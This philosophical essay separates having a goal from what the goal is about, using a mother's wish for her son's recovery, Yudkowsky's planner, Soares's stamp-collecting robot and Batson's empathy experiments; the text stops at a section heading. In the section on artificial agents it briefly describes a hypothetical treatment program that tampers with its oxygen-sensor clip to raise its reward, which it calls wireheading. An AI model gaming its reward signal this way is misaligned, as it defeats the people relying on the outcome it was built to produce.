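# Having a Goal and What the Goal Is About: Specifying Values Without Reference to the Agent's Own States

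## Having a want and what the want is about

Philosophers of desire distinguish between having a goal and what the goal is about. A desire is a state of the person or animal that has it, but it can be for something in the holder, such as a full stomach, or something outside, such as another person's health or good weather next week. Designers of artificial agents face the same distinction when they specify a goal, because they can describe a condition of the world or of the agent itself.

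### Four things in one case

A woman's son is in hospital with pneumonia, and she wants him to recover. The want is a state she is in, while the recovery would be a change in her son's lungs. If the hospital rings with good news, she will believe he has recovered, and the belief will bring her relief, which is a kind of pleasure. People conflate the want, the recovery, the belief and the relief without much trouble, since they usually occur together. "She got what she wanted" could refer to the recovery, the news or her relief.

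Her want is about the boy's recovery, which is the only one of the four that happens outside her. If she died tonight, her want, her belief and her relief would all end, but the boy could go on getting better.

The *holder* is the agent that has the goal, here the woman. *Goal possession* is the fact that she has it, which consists in some state of hers. The *goal referent* is what the goal is about, the state of affairs that would fulfil it, here her son's recovery. "Goal" covers wants of every kind, including thirst and ambition. Goal possession is always a fact about the holder, whether the want is for soup or world peace, so it cannot by itself show what a given want is for. Whether people in fact want anything besides their own satisfaction is a separate and old debate.

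A want is a state of the person who has it, but philosophers disagree about which state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) states the rival theories in the form "For an organism to desire p is for…", where p is a state of affairs. On the most widely held theory, the woman wants her son to recover if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring about his recovery, such as badgering the consultant. Other philosophers say she wants it if she is disposed to feel pleasure when he seems to her to be recovering, or if his recovery seems good to her. Timothy Schroeder identifies the want with a learning mechanism in the brain. On mixed theories, she wants her son to recover if she has enough of the usual signs of wanting it.

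All of these are theories of possession. They differ in what comes after the words "is for", but p is the same in each. Even on the pleasure-based theory, what the woman wants is that her son recovers. The theory uses pleasure to explain what it is for her to have that want, which does not turn it into a want for pleasure.

A want also has properties that its referent lacks. She goes on wanting the recovery while she is asleep, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a standing desire. She may be more ready to act on the want when she is rested and less ready when she is low, without wanting the recovery any less. The recovery itself can be slow or partial. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, uses adjectives like these to show that phrases like "Tom's desire" are ambiguous. "Intense" would describe Tom's state of mind, while "unattainable" would describe the thing he desires.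 "Goal" is ambiguous in the same way, since the goal of a chess program can mean some lines of code or checkmate.

Naming an object is not enough to specify the referent of a want. Someone who wants tea may want to drink a cup soon or to own some eventually, and only one of these might fulfil the want. Most philosophers therefore treat the referent as a state of affairs. A minority think that some desires are simply for objects, partly because animals seem to want things without grasping anything as complicated as a proposition. The usual reply is that even an owl's want for a vole would be satisfied by a particular outcome, presumably eating the vole soon.

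A speaker can also report a want too loosely. In *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, Farokhi Kakesh (2023) discusses Jamie, who says he wants a Persian rug. He means one for his living room, but his mother gives him a wall-hanging. Farokhi Kakesh takes this to show that a report of a desire can be read in more than one way, which is compatible with the desire having a definite content. The woman in the hospital case could have the same problem. If her son leaves hospital with permanently damaged lungs, someone might tell her that he has "recovered", and she would be right to say that this was not what she meant.

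### Which side has to change

The woman's belief that her son has recovered and her want that he recover are about the same state of affairs. Philosophers call this directedness intentionality, or "aboutness," the plainer word used in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The belief and the want differ in what would put things right if the boy is still ill. Her belief is then false, and she should give it up. Her want is unfulfilled rather than false, and his getting better would fulfill it.

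Philosophers call this contrast *direction of fit*. A belief is meant to fit the world, and the world is meant to fit a desire. Their favourite illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which founded the modern philosophy of action. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that if list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the contents of the basket.

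A person can get rid of the mismatch in the wrong way, by changing her mind instead of the world. Lauria (2017), in *The “Guise of the Ought-to-Be”*, recalls the fox in the fable, who cannot reach the grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. Lauria thinks this is a mistake, since the mere fact that a desire faces frustration is no good reason to drop it. The woman could likewise stop caring about her son, or talk herself into believing that he is well. Either would spare her some distress but do nothing for his lungs.

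Philosophers disagree about what the metaphor of fit literally means. One proposal is that the world *ought* to conform to a desire, and another is that desires *tend to cause* the world to conform to them. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a volume on the nature of desire, list direction of fit among the dogmas of the subject and name several philosophers who reject the metaphor. The distinction between possession and referent relies on only part of the metaphor, the idea that a desire has fulfilment conditions and that whether they are met depends on the state of affairs the desire is about, as the fulfilment of the woman's want depends on the boy.

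### Two senses of "satisfied"

The word "satisfied" causes confusion here because it applies both to wants and to people. On what philosophers call the standard view, a desire that p is satisfied if and only if p obtains. Heathwood notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that the holder need not know that p obtains or feel anything about it. A satisfied person, however, feels a certain way. It is clearer to call the first *fulfilment*, meaning that the wanted state of affairs obtains, and the second *felt satisfaction*, meaning the pleasure or relief that the holder feels on believing a want fulfilled.

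The fulfilment of a want and the feeling of satisfaction can each occur without the other. The best-known case of fulfilment without the feeling is Derek Parfit's, quoted in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, an essay on wellbeing. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people take to be a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again. The stranger is later cured, but Parfit never hears of it, so his want is fulfilled without his feeling any satisfaction.

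Parfit used this case for a different purpose, to ask whether the stranger's cure makes life go better for the person who wanted it. He thought it implausible that it does. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* goes further and argues that nobody benefits from a fulfilled desire without being aware of its fulfilment. A reader could accept all of that and still grant that the desire was fulfilled. Parfit's question assumes that it was, because if the stranger had died, there would be no fulfilled desire to ask about. Whether the thing someone wanted has come about is therefore a separate question from whether it is good for them.

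A person can also feel satisfied without getting what they wanted. Farokhi Kakesh imagines someone eating something blindfolded after being told that it is chocolate cake. It tastes and smells right, and the eater enjoys it and feels satisfied, but it is not the chocolate cake they wanted. For a more serious case, suppose a clerk at the hospital mixes up two files and tells the woman that her son is out of danger when he is not. Her relief is real, but when she learns of the mistake, she will think that she never had what she wanted, rather than that she had it for a few hours and then lost it.

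She very likely also wants to *know* that he is well, but this is a second want, about her own knowledge, and it does not make the first want about her own mind. *Hidden Desires*, an article defending the desire theory of wellbeing, treats it as a separate desire to know whether one's desires are satisfied. If the boy recovers and the letter goes astray, the first want is fulfilled and the second is not. Wanting to know is also different from wanting to believe. The clerk's mistake gives her the belief that he has recovered, but not the knowledge, because he has not recovered.

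Shaw points out another sense of "satisfied" that fits appetites best. Hunger is satisfied in this sense when it ends in the normal way, through eating. A pill that erased the appetite would also end the hunger, but nobody would say that the pill had satisfied it. Shaw cites Wittgenstein's joke about Bertrand Russell, who had seemed to assume that a desire is for whatever ends it. Wittgenstein replied that, in that case, a man who wants an apple and loses his appetite to a punch in the stomach must have wanted the punch.

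The joke bears on the hospital case. Many philosophers accept a principle that Lauria calls the "death of desire", which holds that a desire for something ends once the person believes that thing is the case. A man who knows he is looking at Niagara Falls can want to go on looking, but he can no longer simply want to see the Falls. If the principle is right (some philosophers reject it), the woman's want ends because of her belief, and the clerk's mistaken call ends it just as a correct one would. That doesn't mean she wanted a phone call. What ends a want is a fact about having the want, and it can be a poor guide to what the want is about.

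### Terms for artificial agents

The formal theory of agents has its own terms for much of this. Suppose a hospital uses a computer program to choose the boy's treatment, and the program tracks his condition with a finger clip that measures his blood oxygen.

A *world state* is a complete description of how things are at a given time. It includes the condition of the boy's lungs and the position of the clip. It also includes the contents of the program's own memory, because the computer is also a physical object in the hospital.

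An *observation* is what reaches the agent through its sensors, as distinct from the state of the world that caused it. A reading of 97 percent, for example, is an observation. The program could receive that same reading because a boy is recovering, or because he is still sick and his sensor clip has slipped onto a nurse's finger.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. The program's utility function might assign 1 to a full recovery, 0.6 to survival with damaged lungs and 0 to death. Decision theorists work out a person's numbers from their choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have proved that if a person is minimally rational, enough facts about which of two things the person prefers determine how strong those preferences are. "Utility" in this sense is not an amount of pleasure.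 Heathwood traces the modern usage to decision theory, where Frank Ramsey in 1926 explained good and bad simply as what a given person desires or is averse to.

*Expected utility* is a number assigned to an action. It is the sum of the utilities of the action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the action, o ranges over the outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action, and U(o) is its utility. If the first drug offers a 90 percent chance of full recovery and a 10 percent chance of death, its expected utility is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90. If a second drug offers an 80 percent chance of full recovery and a 20 percent chance of survival with damaged lungs, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the second drug. If the utility of survival with damaged lungs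 were 0.4 instead, the second drug's expected utility would be 0.88 and the agent would pick the first.

A *reward* is a number that an agent receives, during training or in operation, as a score for its behaviour. The hospital might give the program a reward of 1 for every hour the reading stays above 95 percent. In the example above, utility depends on what happens to the boy, but the reward depends on the clip, so it can be high while he is dying, much as the woman's relief could be. Tampering with the clip to get a high score would be a case of what researchers call wireheading. The comparison with relief does not imply that the program feels anything.

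The designer of such a program can therefore choose what to specify. One specification gives the highest value to outcomes in which the boy is well. Another gives it to outcomes in which the program receives high readings or high rewards. The program would have to store either one in its own memory, so having the goal is internal in both cases, and only what the goal is about differs. The woman's want doesn't mention her beliefs or feelings, which suggests that a description of what an agent is to value need not mention the agent's own states. She still wants the boy to get well even though she learns about him only through bedside visits and telephone calls, just as a program has only its observations to go on.

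## How an inner evaluation can steer toward an outer result

The program that chooses the boy's treatment works on numbers in its memory and never touches his lungs, much as his mother deliberates about him in her head. But what the program or the mother is trying to bring about need not be inside the memory or the head. Going through what a very simple planner does is the easiest way to see why.

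### The planning loop

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality, describes such a planner in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). It has a list of possible actions and a list of possible outcomes. It also has a utility function, and a set of predictions that give the probability of each outcome for each action. Yudkowsky's patient is a sister with pneumonia. With the boy in her place and the same probabilities, the planner works like this:

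1. It lists the actions, which are to give penicillin or not to give it.
2. It predicts what each action might lead to. With penicillin, the boy lives with probability 0.9 and dies with probability 0.1. Without it, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.
3. It applies the utility function to each predicted outcome. "The boy lives" gets 1 and "the boy dies" gets 0.
4. It weights these numbers by the probabilities and adds them up, which gives an expected utility of 0.9 for penicillin and 0.3 for no penicillin.
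5. It picks the action with the higher total.

All five steps happen inside the planner, but acting on its choice raises the boy's chance of survival. The utility function gives a higher number to futures in which he lives, and the planner correctly predicts what penicillin does, so when it picks the option with the larger number, it also picks the better medicine.

The planner's predictions matter as much as its utility function. Yudkowsky points out that someone who believed penicillin caused pneumonia would want to withhold it. A planner with that belief and the same utility function would still have a goal about the boy, but would make him worse off. Yudkowsky distinguishes a *terminal value*, which the planner values for itself and which belongs in the utility function, from an *instrumental value*, such as the value of giving penicillin, which depends on what the planner expects to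 follow. In his example, a man pockets his car keys because he wants chocolate from the supermarket. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the chocolate, he takes the keys out again.

Yudkowsky doesn't offer this as a practical design. To plan several moves ahead, the planner would have to treat each whole sequence of moves as one action, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. An "outcome" also has to include every consequence that matters. If curing the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, both events belong to the same outcome. A brother who lets her die to prevent this still values her life for itself.

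### An imagined event and an imagined imagining

The utility function receives a description of a possible future, built by the planner, and never the boy himself. This is the strongest reason for thinking that the planner can only care about its own contents, and Yudkowsky answers it with a comparison to quotation. The word "snow" is not snow, but it refers to something cold that falls from the sky, not to another word. Likewise, the mother's thought "my son is alive" is a state of her mind, but it is about a living boy.

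She could instead have a goal about the thought. Her utility function would give its high number to a different description, "I believe 'my son is alive'". To apply this function, she would need to predict her own future beliefs. Yudkowsky compares confusing the two levels to grinding up a recipe and adding it to the cake batter.

Either way a representation goes into the utility function, so that fact can't settle whether her goal is about her son or about herself.

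### A drug for the parent

In ordinary life the two goals are hard to tell apart. Suppose the mother will find out what happens to her son, and her only options are to give him penicillin or do nothing. A utility function over his survival assigns 0.9 to penicillin and 0.3 to doing nothing. A utility function over her belief that he has recovered assigns the same values, so she gives him penicillin in either case.

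In a variation of this case, there is also a drug that does nothing for the boy but leaves his mother certain that he has recovered. She can have this drug or the penicillin, but not both.

| Action | He lives and she believes it | He dies and she believes he lives | He dies and she knows it | Expected utility, if his survival counts | Expected utility, if her belief counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
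| Penicillin | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Belief drug | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A mother whose utility function is over her son's survival gives him the penicillin, which has an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the belief drug. If her utility function is instead over her own belief about his survival, she takes the belief drug, which has an expected utility of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the penicillin. An observer who knew the odds could tell from her choice which of the two goals she had.

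The first mother can foresee that the drug would make her certain that everything had turned out as she wanted. But she chooses before taking it, using her current utility function and predictions. She predicts a 70 percent chance that the boy will be dead and she will be contented, and her utility function assigns that future a value of 0 no matter how contented she would be.

The test only works when the two goals require different choices. If she could have both drugs, taking both would be a best choice under either utility function, so an observer who saw her do so would learn nothing about which function she had.

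Most parents presumably care about both things. Let *w* be the weight a mother gives to her son's survival, and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to her own belief. Penicillin scores 0.9 whatever *w* is, since it scores 0.9 on both counts. The belief drug scores

0.3*w* + 1.0(1 − *w*) = 1 − 0.7*w*,

which is less than 0.9 only if *w* is more than 1/7. A mother who chooses penicillin therefore doesn't care about her belief alone, but she might still give it almost six-sevenths of the weight. A less effective medicine makes a harder test. If penicillin worked only half the time, she would choose it only if *w* were above 5/7.

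### The type error

Yudkowsky argues against an imaginary philosopher who holds that everyone cares only about their own states of mind. On this view, a mother wants only to believe that her son is doing well, because the belief makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the way of a truck, which won't make her happy. The philosopher replies that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to that decision.

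Yudkowsky calls the philosopher's argument a "type error", which is the error many programming languages report when a program supplies one type of data where another belongs, such as a name instead of a date. In the planner, outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility. Both are numbers, but they measure different things. The philosopher first made a claim about utilities, that the mother ranks futures only by the state of her own mind. When the truck example challenged that claim, he switched to her expected utilities and said that this action ranked highest with her when she chose it. But any planner of this kind picks the action it ranks highest, whether its utility function is over children, stamps or its own pleasure. The mother's choice of her highest-ranked action therefore doesn't show what she ranks futures by.

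G. E. Moore had separated these two claims a century earlier, in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). His example is wanting a glass of port. He grants that the idea of drinking it always causes some pleasure, and that this pleasure helps to produce the desire. Pleasure is then a cause of the desire, but it would be the object of the desire only if the drinker were thinking of a pleasure still to come. Moore credits F. H. Bradley with the distinction "between a pleasant thought and the thought of a pleasure." The drinker already has the first kind of pleasure before he gets any port, so it can hardly be what he is after. Similarly, if the mother's feeling of importance moves her to push her son clear, she has that feeling before she acts, so pushing him clear is not a way of getting it.

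Yudkowsky gives the philosopher a bad reply, which makes his own case easier to argue. A commenter on the essay suggests a better one. The mother may foresee a life of grief and guilt if she lets her son die, and prefer no experience at all to that. This reply contains no type error. If a lifetime of grief scores −5 and being dead scores 0, a mother who cares only about her own mind will still step in front of the truck, so the truck case can't refute a philosopher who gives this reply. The belief drug is a better test because it would also spare her the grief and guilt. If she turns it down and chooses the penicillin, the wish to avoid grief can't explain her choice.

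The phrase "type error" also relies on one way of setting up decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts two of the best-known versions. Leonard Savage's, from 1954, keeps the utility of outcomes separate from the expected utility of acts, as Yudkowsky does. Richard Jeffrey's, from 1965, does not. For Jeffrey, acts and outcomes are both propositions, and a single measure of desirability covers them all:

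Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Here the pᵢ are the different ways p could be true, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each, given p. "I push my son clear" has a desirability in the same sense as "my son is alive", so a programming language built on Jeffrey's theory would report no error. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which prefers Jeffrey's approach, counts it as an advantage that an agent's beliefs and desires can cover propositions about herself, such as "I will do X". A philosopher who commented on Yudkowsky's essay instead took the type error as a reason to assign values only to complete states of the world.

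The choice between Savage and Jeffrey matters because in Jeffrey's theory an agent can coherently want to perform an act for its own sake, or want the feeling that comes with it. Another of Yudkowsky's commenters makes a similar point in defense of duty-based ethics, in which an agent can judge whether to do an act without evaluating any outcome. But Jeffrey's theory doesn't make the imaginary philosopher right. Desirability measures how much the mother wants each thing, and high desirability is not another thing she wants. If he thinks she wanted a feeling, he has to claim that she values that feeling, and we can then test that claim with a case like the belief drug.

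### The stamp collector

Nate Soares's parable of the stamp collector (2015) illustrates the same mistake with a machine. Some naive philosophers find a robot that always picks whichever option will leave it with the most stamps. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it can soon trade them for stamps. Then the philosophers discover that the robot runs a program that builds a model of the world from a few sensors. They reason that the program has no access to the real stamps, only to its own memory. They conclude that the robot can't be collecting stamps and must be trying to maximise a stamp counter in its head.

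Soares objects that the program has no more direct access to the counter than to the stamps. The counter is hardware, and the program changes it by causing something to happen, just as it does when it moves the robot's arm to pick up a stamp. The philosophers are picturing a little person inside the robot who can reach the memory but not the stamps. They also haven't explained how the robot chooses, since "it chooses whatever raises the counter" takes choosing for granted just as much as "it chooses whatever gets it stamps". Soares instead explains the choice by the planning loop, in which the program predicts how many stamps the robot would have after each action and outputs the action with the highest prediction.

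He agrees that someone could build a robot that maximised its counter, and he has a test for it. The narrator offers the robot a choice between one stamp and ten extra points on its counter. It takes the stamp, even when the offer rises to an astronomically large number of points. The philosophers decide that refusing the points must have given the robot more "stampyness" than accepting them would have. When the robot also refuses to have its counter set to the maximum, they propose a second hidden counter that goes up at the moment of choice. By now they would accept any choice as evidence for a counter. They are reasoning like the philosopher who said that the mother acted for her feeling of importance.

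Soares made the robot up, so its choices are not evidence about any real machine. The parable shows how the counter theory could fail a test and how its defenders could protect it from failing. Soares also says that the counter theory is more complicated and therefore deserves less credence. This is fair for a robot that already predicts numbers of stamps, since the counter would be an extra step. It is less obvious for other designs, because an engineer may find it simpler to build an agent whose utility function takes a signal as input than one that has to recognise stamps.

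The test also requires the robot to understand the offer. Suppose a robot does maximise its counter, but its model of the world doesn't include people changing the counter directly. It expects the counter to go up only when it gets a stamp, so it takes the stamp every time, as Soares's robot does. A robot's refusal of the points therefore doesn't show that its goal is about stamps unless it correctly predicted what accepting them would do.

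A similar difficulty arises with people. *Thoughts on The Replacing Guilt Series*, a critical commentary on Soares's essays, quotes his second thought experiment, in which you live alone in the woods with your old dog. A psychologist offers you a dollar to let them shoot the dog, wipe your memory of the conversation, and alter your perceptions so that everything seems as it would have if the dog had lived. Soares expects most people to refuse, and takes this as a sign that they care about more than their own experience.

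The commentary replies that if you would never notice any difference, nothing important has changed and you should take the dollar. This assumes what it needs to prove, because the dog is dead and the dispute is about whether someone can care about that without ever noticing it. A reader answers with the case of a person being tortured on a spaceship that is moving away from you so fast that you and the ship can never affect each other again. You can still coherently want that person to be rescued. The commentary's better point is that someone might refuse because they don't trust the psychologist, or because they apply, without thinking, the good rule of thumb of preferring real things to fakes. I also find it hard to imagine a parent really believing that the belief drug works, so a mother who turned it down might simply have doubted it.

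### People who are not maximisers

The penicillin example assumes two utility functions. It proves that a planner of this kind can have a goal about something outside itself, and that such a goal can lead to different choices from a goal about its own beliefs. It doesn't prove that any particular mother or machine has the outward goal. We can't look up a person's utility function, and a person may not have one.

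There is good evidence that people's choices often don't fit any utility function. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of it with two choices:

- $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- A 34 percent chance of $2,400, or a 33 percent chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise.

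Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If they maximised expected utility, with the utility of getting nothing set at 0, their first choice would mean that 0.34 × U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × U($2,500). Their second choice would mean that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both choices.

Decision theorists don't require people to go through the five steps in their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes expected utility as a theory of how people should decide from its use in economics as a theory of how they do. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* adds that rational people need only act *as if* they maximised expected utility, and need not have the concept. This answers the objection that nobody does the calculations, but not Allais's objection, because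 his subjects don't choose even as if they maximised expected utility.

The argument requires much less of the planner than the full theory does. A mother may imagine her son with the penicillin and without it, and choose the future in which he is more likely to live. Even if she has no precise probabilities and can't say how his recovery compares with some quite different good, she still chooses by comparing futures, and the comparison can be about him. Allais's subjects break a rule about how to combine the chances of different outcomes, but this has no bearing on whether those outcomes are mental states or sums of money. The exact figures depend on the theory, so the 1/7 above is not a measurement of a real parent.

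The argument is less useful when people don't choose by comparing futures. A nurse who gives the penicillin because it is on the chart may be following a routine, in which case her action is poor evidence of what she wants for the boy.

Allais's case raises the same problem as "stampyness". One could defend his subjects by saying that getting nothing is worse for someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorist who accepts this has to include it in the description of the outcome, so that "nothing, after turning down a sure thing" is a different outcome from "nothing". The two choices may then fit a utility function. Sometimes that description is right, because people do mind such things. But a theorist who can redescribe outcomes after seeing the choices can also say that the mother refused the belief drug to avoid feeling shame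 as she took it, which makes her goal about herself again. The belief drug tests what she wants only if the experimenter decides beforehand which feelings count as part of the outcome, then checks whether she would still refuse a belief drug that also removed those feelings.

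## Whether people want anything besides their own satisfaction

A planner can have a goal about something outside itself, but whether people do is a separate question. Psychological egoists think everyone ultimately wants only their own good. Psychological hedonists are egoists who think this good is pleasure, including relief from pain. Both accept that the mother wants her son to recover from pneumonia, but they say she wants it because of what his recovery will do for her.

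The debate is about what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls ultimate desires, which are desires for something for its own sake, like Yudkowsky's terminal values. Altruists claim only that some people sometimes have an ultimate desire for another person's wellbeing, so they can accept that most motives are selfish. Egoists have to deny that anyone ever has such a desire.

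Egoism and altruism could both be wrong about what people ultimately want. A man who ruins himself to hurt an enemy doesn't seem to want his own good, and he certainly doesn't want his enemy's. People may also want great art to survive, or want to do their duty, for no further reason. An ultimate desire of that kind would refute egoism without showing that anyone wants another person's good.

### The case for egoism

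The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* notes that few major philosophers have explicitly held the view, which is most often attributed to Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham. Among social scientists, however, it was arguably the dominant account of motivation for much of the twentieth century. Batson and Shaw (1991), who oppose the view, concede in *Evidence for Altruism* that it is simple. It would explain everything people do by one kind of ultimate aim, whereas their own theory needs at least two.

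Egoists also offer explanations for the cases that look worst for them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades might have wanted to escape a lifetime of guilt, expected admiration or a reward in heaven, or misjudged the danger. In the early eighteenth century, Bernard Mandeville said that someone who catches a baby about to fall into a fire does so to spare himself the pain of seeing it fall. The rescuer may sincerely deny this, but people are often wrong about their own motives.

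John Clarke, a Yorkshire schoolmaster, offered a more systematic argument in 1726. Tilley (2015), in *John Clarke of Hull’s Argument for Psychological Egoism*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If we desire something, we are uneasy about the lack of it.
2. If we are uneasy about the lack of something, we regard it as a source of pleasure.
3. Therefore, if we desire something, we regard it as a source of pleasure.

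The second premise is easier to defend than it looks, because Clarke counts relief from uneasiness as pleasure. If the mother is uneasy about her son's illness, she surely knows that his recovery would end it. The first premise, which Clarke took from John Locke, is harder to defend. Tilley imagines reading about a distant stranger who is trying to make the world's largest popcorn ball. He would rather she succeeded but detects no uneasiness in himself about it.

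If both of Clarke's premises are true, they show only that the mother expects her son's recovery to bring her relief. A hedonist has to show that she wants him to recover *because* it will bring her relief. Clarke thought he had proved this stronger claim, but he would have to add the "because" to his second premise, and as Tilley points out, nothing about being uneasy over the lack of a thing supports that. She could want her son's recovery for his sake, be miserable until it happens, and know that it will end her misery.

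### Whose want it is and what it is for

Two quite different arguments for egoism are easily confused. One starts from the fact that every want belongs to the person who has it. If a mother wants her son to recover, that want is hers, and so is the relief she will feel if he does, so according to this argument she must be acting for herself. The other is the psychological claim that people's ultimate aim is in fact pleasure.

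Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, answered the first argument in his eleventh sermon, on loving one's neighbour (second edition, 1729). In the modernised text of *Five Sermons* (2010), he grants that love of a neighbour is as much a person's own affection as self-love is, and that the pleasure of gratifying it is also his own, but argues that if this made it self-love, nobody could ever act from anything else. We would then need new words for the difference between a man who coolly pursues his own advantage and one who accepts certain ruin to help a friend. Their actions are alike only in that each comes from the man's own inclination and gratifies it, and they differ in what that inclination is towards.

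Butler distinguishes having a goal from what the goal is about. The first argument relies only on a want belonging to the person who has it, which is true of every want, including a want to relieve a stranger's pain.

The psychological claim contains no such mistake and might be true. Batson and Shaw distinguish a weak form of hedonism, on which reaching a goal always brings pleasure, from a strong form, on which pleasure is always the goal. An altruist can accept the weak form, since the pleasure could be a side effect. Hobbes's best-known remark on the subject is similarly ambiguous between a truism and a substantial claim. He wrote that people give only to benefit themselves, because giving is voluntary and every man's aim in acting voluntarily is "his own good". This is true and consistent with altruism if a man's "own good" means whatever he is trying to bring about, but if it means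 a benefit to him, Hobbes has asserted egoism without arguing for it.

### Butler's stone

Butler also had an argument against the psychological claim. He observed that there would be no more enjoyment in eating food than in swallowing a stone if people didn't have an appetite for one more than for the other. The philosopher Elliott Sober calls this "Butler's stone". Its steps are roughly these:

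1. People get pleasure from some things, such as eating, and none from others, such as swallowing stones.
2. The difference is that they already have an appetite for food. Eating pleases them because it fulfils that appetite, and it wouldn't please them otherwise.
3. So the appetite has to exist before the pleasure does.
4. So the appetite is for the food itself, as distinct from the pleasure of eating it.

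The second step is false as a claim about all pleasures, since a cool breeze can please someone who had no desire for one. Tilley (2018) therefore reads it in *Butler's Stone* as a claim about some pleasures, which is all Butler needs. The mother's relief is a plausible example. A man visiting someone else on the same ward might overhear the good news about her son and feel very little, because he did not particularly want the boy to recover.

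Sober (1992) objects that the conclusion doesn't follow, because Butler's premises concern what people want, while hedonism is a theory about why they want it. Suppose someone expects to enjoy a meal, comes to want it for that reason, eats it and enjoys it. The pleasure came after the desire, as Butler says. But the *expectation* of pleasure came before the desire and produced it, so the person wanted the food for the sake of pleasure.

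In 1751, the Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to defend an argument like Butler's. He reasoned that doing a kind deed won't gratify me if I have no desire to do it, so I can't expect the gratification until I have the desire. The expectation of pleasure therefore can't be what produces the desire. Tilley replies that people can expect to enjoy a thing before they want it. In his paper on Clarke, he describes someone who has never tried skydiving or anything like it, but is told by a friend who knows both them and the sport that they would certainly love it. They could believe the friend, come to want to jump because of the promised pleasure, and then enjoy the jump because by then they wanted it.

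That is a believable history for a want to go skydiving, but a strange one for the mother, since nobody had to tell her that her son's recovery would be a relief. The obvious reason she expects relief is that she already wants him well, which is Kames's point. A hedonist could answer that she remembers her relief when he got over earlier illnesses, but if that relief also depended on a prior want, the same question arises about the first illness. The hedonist can stop the regress by saying that a child's crying is unpleasant in itself, as a cold draught is, and that she learned to want whatever stopped it. This explanation is possible, so Kames hasn't refuted hedonism, but a hedonist does need it to account for the mother's want.

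Some philosophers think Butler was arguing against a cruder theory, which Tilley calls reductive hedonism. On that theory, wanting a new watch is really wanting the pleasure of owning one, and people who say they want the watch are speaking loosely. Butler's argument will persuade most people who are tempted by this theory, but not a committed reductive hedonist, who will object that the second step already assumes that an appetite can be for food.

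Tilley concludes that the argument removes a popular reason for believing hedonism. People notice that they normally feel pleasure when they get what they want, and they infer that pleasure was probably what they were after. If Butler is right about where such pleasures come from, a better explanation of the mother's relief is that she wanted her son to recover and he has. She would feel it whether she had wanted his recovery for his sake or for her own, so her relief isn't evidence for either. Tilley finds Butler's premise plausible but doesn't defend it. Hedonism might still be true even if the premise is, and deciding that takes a different kind of evidence.

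### Elaine and the electric shocks

The belief drug would reveal the mother's aim by making her choose between two things she might want. C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues designed their experiments on the same principle, to find out why people who feel empathy for someone are more likely to help. By empathy they meant feeling sympathetic, compassionate or tender towards a person in need. They distinguished this from personal distress, which is feeling upset or anxious oneself. According to their empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathy produces an ultimate desire to relieve the other person's need. The most popular egoistic explanation is that people who feel empathy for someone find it unpleasant to watch them suffer, and help in order to stop feeling that way. If so, they should be just as happy to leave, provided leaving is easy.

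In the first of these experiments, published in 1981 as *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, each student watched what appeared to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals as she worked on a task. Elaine was an actress, and the broadcast was a recording. She clearly appeared to be suffering, and she said that a childhood accident had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter then asked whether the student would take her place.

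The researchers varied two things. They told half the students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the other half that they could go. To vary empathy, they showed each student a questionnaire on values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled out, with answers either very like the student's own or very unlike them. This gave four groups of eleven. The percentages who agreed to take the shocks were:

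| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Hard to leave | 64% | 82% |

When empathy was low, far fewer people helped if they could walk away, as one would expect of people trying to end their own discomfort. An easy exit made no such difference when empathy was high, and ten of the eleven students in that group who could have left offered to take the shocks. The groups were tiny, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments of this design.

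One later study was a partial exception. The researchers told students that the shocks would be the strongest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who reported a good deal of empathy then tended to leave if leaving was easy. Batson's group had predicted this, reasoning that a desire to avoid pain can outweigh a real desire to help someone. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis compatible with both helping and leaving, so this result supports it less than the others do.

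### Other things a helper might be after

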